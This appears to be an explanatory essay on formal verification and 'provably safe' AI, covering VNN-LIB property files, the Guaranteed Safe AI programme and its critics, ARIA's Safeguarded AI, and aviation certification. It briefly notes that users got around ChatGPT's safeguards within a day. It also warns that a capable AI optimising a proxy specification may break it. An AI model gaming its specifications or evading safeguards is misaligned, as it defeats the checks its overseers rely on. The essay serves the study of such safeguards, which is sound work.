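Engineers can verify a vision-based controller by replacing its camera with an image generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that the generator inputs that vary the scenery have no physical meaning, so engineers have to choose wide ranges for them, and the set of pictures becomes far too large. The paper proposes a deterministic generator instead, and splits the range of whichever physical quantity, such as position, most affects the controller's actions.

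### Writing the property down

VNN-LIB 1.0, the original format for properties, assumes one network with one input list and one output list. To verify a model that takes an image and an instruction, a user would have to join the two inputs into one list and add layers that separate them again. To check a property that compares two networks, or two runs of one network, the user has to merge them into a single file and add layers for any calculation the format cannot express. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one a company deploys. Merging also prevents a verifier from reusing one copy's bounds for another copy of the same network.

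VNN-LIB 2.0, which they presented in May 2026, allows several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. It can also refer to values inside a network, so an author could set a condition on an embedding. Here is a property for a very small version of FEARL's safety network, without the line that states the format's version:

```
(declare-network safety
  (declare-input distance real [1])
  (declare-input context real [1])
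  (declare-output score real [2]))

(assert (and (>= distance[0] 0.0) (<= distance[0] 0.3)))
(assert (and (>= context[0] -1.0) (<= context[0] 1.0)))
(assert (>= score[0] score[1]))
```

The inputs are the distance to an obstacle in metres and a number from the large model. The outputs are the scores for "forward" and "stop". As in version 1.0, the file describes a counterexample, which here is an obstacle within 30 centimetres and a "forward" score at least as high as the "stop" score. "Unsat" therefore means that "stop" always scores higher than "forward" at such distances, whatever number the large model sends.

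The word "real" lets the verifier treat the network as if it computed with exact numbers. Writing "float32" instead requires an answer about single-precision arithmetic, including its rounding. Version 1.0 could not express this distinction. Verifiers do not have to support all the new features, and a tool can declare, for example, that it accepts only queries about a single network.

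## The dispute over proving frontier models safe, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether developers could prove that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, will not cause harm. They disagree about whether any computer could find such a proof and whether anyone can write down exactly what it should prove. A VNN-LIB file can specify exact conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, but concerns about advanced AI are mostly about its effects on the world.

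### Proofs about code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that every powerful AI system should carry a proof that it meets requirements set by humans. They reason that even a malicious and extremely intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would work only after checking one.

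They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally be ordinary program code rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and an AI tool would then convert what it had learned into code. They don't propose to bound the activations of a trillion-parameter network. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which a tool studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data.

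Addition is an easy case because a programmer could have written the program. Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that translates or converses as well as a language model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that explicit code will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro had already argued that networks owe their advantage to how they learn rather than how they run.

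The proposal also depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a proof checker of only 300 lines. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to search through them, partly by dividing proofs into parts. If each symbol has two options, a proof of 40 symbols has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols have about 2.1 million in total.

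Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They base this on the finite number of states in a computer and on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. But the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length. For the classifier with 3^3072 storable images around one photograph, a list of the network's answers to all of them would be a valid proof, but no computer could finish it.

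### Checking a plan instead of a network

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI or its output against both, though the AI can remain a black box.

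Suppose an AI plans the water supply for a 100-litre tank that now contains 60 litres. In the world model, households draw between 5 and 10 litres an hour. The specification requires the tank to contain at least 20 litres and never overflow. The AI proposes to add 12 litres an hour for three hours.

| After | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 62 litres | 67 litres |
| 2 hours | 64 litres | 74 litres |
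| 3 hours | 66 litres | 81 litres |

The plan meets the specification, and the proof takes a few additions and subtractions. The proof would be the same whether the plan came from a small program or a model with a trillion parameters. Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. That is a good reason not to try to verify the model's weights, but it doesn't affect a check like this one, which only examines the plan.

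The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a world model that may itself be wrong. If a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

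(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers validated frontier models mainly by independent testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. By the counting rule used for certificates over prompts, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about three in a million. They add that the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

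### A proof covers the model, not the world

Doubts about such proofs predate the two proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised.

Andrew Dickson makes a more practical case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used formal verification on the software of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed against bugs in the program, but not against a defective transistor or a failed landing. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

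Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation modeled 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a property is easy to write. For example, it could require that no order contains any 50 consecutive letters from the genome of a listed virus, though it would not cover a dangerous virus missing from the list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies to that proposal and to Tegmark and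 Omohundro's demand for designs that are provably safe for humans.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. The water tank's model similarly assumes that household water use stays within limits, without predicting the amount. If a monitor detects conditions outside the model's limits, a simpler backup controller can take over.

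The difficulty is the same as with loose bounds in a verifier, where a range wide enough to be certainly true may be too wide to prove anything. If households might draw up to 40 litres an hour, the same plan could leave as little as 4 litres after two hours, and the verifier would have to reject it even if nobody used that much. One critic, in a comment on the supporters' reply, asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. A model in which people might do anything after reading a chatbot's answer would be sound, but it could not be used to prove any answer safe. Another commenter calls it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind can be precise enough to be useful.

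Hatfield-Dodds says the world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather have researchers examine the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This has some force, because a reviewer who reads the tank's model can ask what happens if a pipe leaks, but would have more trouble finding the assumption about leaks inside a trained network. But the response doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model of a person or a society.

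Dickson also asks how users would know that a proof describes the system they are using, since someone talking to a chatbot over the internet may receive a valid proof about a different one. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would require continuous inspection of the hardware and software, which leading AI companies are unlikely to allow. In a first reply to the essay, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific comments but draws different conclusions, because he expects both more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

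### Writing the property down

Better mathematics would help find proofs, but someone still has to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a formal definition would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dickson raises a similar problem with misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

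A simpler substitute for the real requirement can forbid harmless answers and allow harmful ones. For example, a property that forbids any answer naming a poison would prevent a chatbot from telling a parent what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, but would still let it describe how to make a poison without naming it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that works in normal situations may stop working when a capable system optimises for it.

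A requirement for a whole system is sometimes easier to define than one for its parts. Engineers can require that a car keep a certain distance from every object around it, even though no one has a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. To prove that the car meets this requirement, they still need a world model that covers the errors of its sensors.

AI tools have quickly become better at finding proofs. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that they could prove existing code correct in 96 per cent of test cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the tools had to write the code as well, they succeeded in 27 per cent of cases in the language Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny.

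In the second test, humans wrote the specifications. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A better prover would find the proof sooner but wouldn't correct the specification.

The British research agency ARIA faced the same issue in Safeguarded AI, a funding programme that Dalrymple started. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay for specialised AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) reports that £18 million went to verification tools instead. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit these carefully. The programme therefore also funds ways for people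 to write specifications and find mistakes in them.

The two difficulties can occur separately or together:

| | Computation feasible now | Computation out of reach now |
|---|---|---|
| Exact property | A collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" in a defined situation | A large language model's next word stays the same for every small change to its embeddings |
| No exact property | A small filter recognises every request for medical advice | A chatbot never gives harmful advice |

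A faster verifier can solve the problem at the top right but neither problem in the bottom row. The safeNLP filters belong at the bottom left because α,β-CROWN decided every problem about them, but the boxes of embeddings only roughly matched the sentences that mattered. Even with an agreed definition of harmful advice, the computation for a large chatbot would still have to be done.

### Small components with exact requirements

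Critics and supporters agree most about the top left of the table. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving the software in cars, drones and power plants. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a replacement for other AI safety work. A verified tool that recommends actions becomes an agent once someone connects it to a robot and runs it in a loop.

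ARIA's programme has moved in this direction too. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown on real systems, including a helicopter, that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers. Security requirements can also be fairly exact. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

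These proofs concern ordinary software. For neural networks, the clearest industrial example comes from aviation. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a report on using formal methods to assess the robustness of machine-learning models. The test case, according to slides by Collins Aerospace (2023), was a model that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. An exact requirement for such a model might be that a small sensor error never changes the estimate by more than a set number of hours. The slides present formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" with several certification objectives. EASA and Collins Aerospace also say that the tools need to scale better before they can handle models with many inputs.

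EASA also used the report in a research project it had launched in 2022, described in *The research objectives and expected outcome*. The project studied drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection during maintenance. Only collision avoidance has the few inputs and exact rules that suit today's verifiers. Engineers can now check the ACAS Xu networks in MATLAB, using MathWorks' 2026 interface to α,β-CROWN.

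That does not amount to certification. In the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described ED-324 / ARP6983, the standard for machine learning on aircraft, as still in development. The ACAS Xu properties also concern the network's advice, not whether two aircraft collide. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers would also need a model of how the aircraft move and respond to the advice, and the proof would hold only where that model was right.
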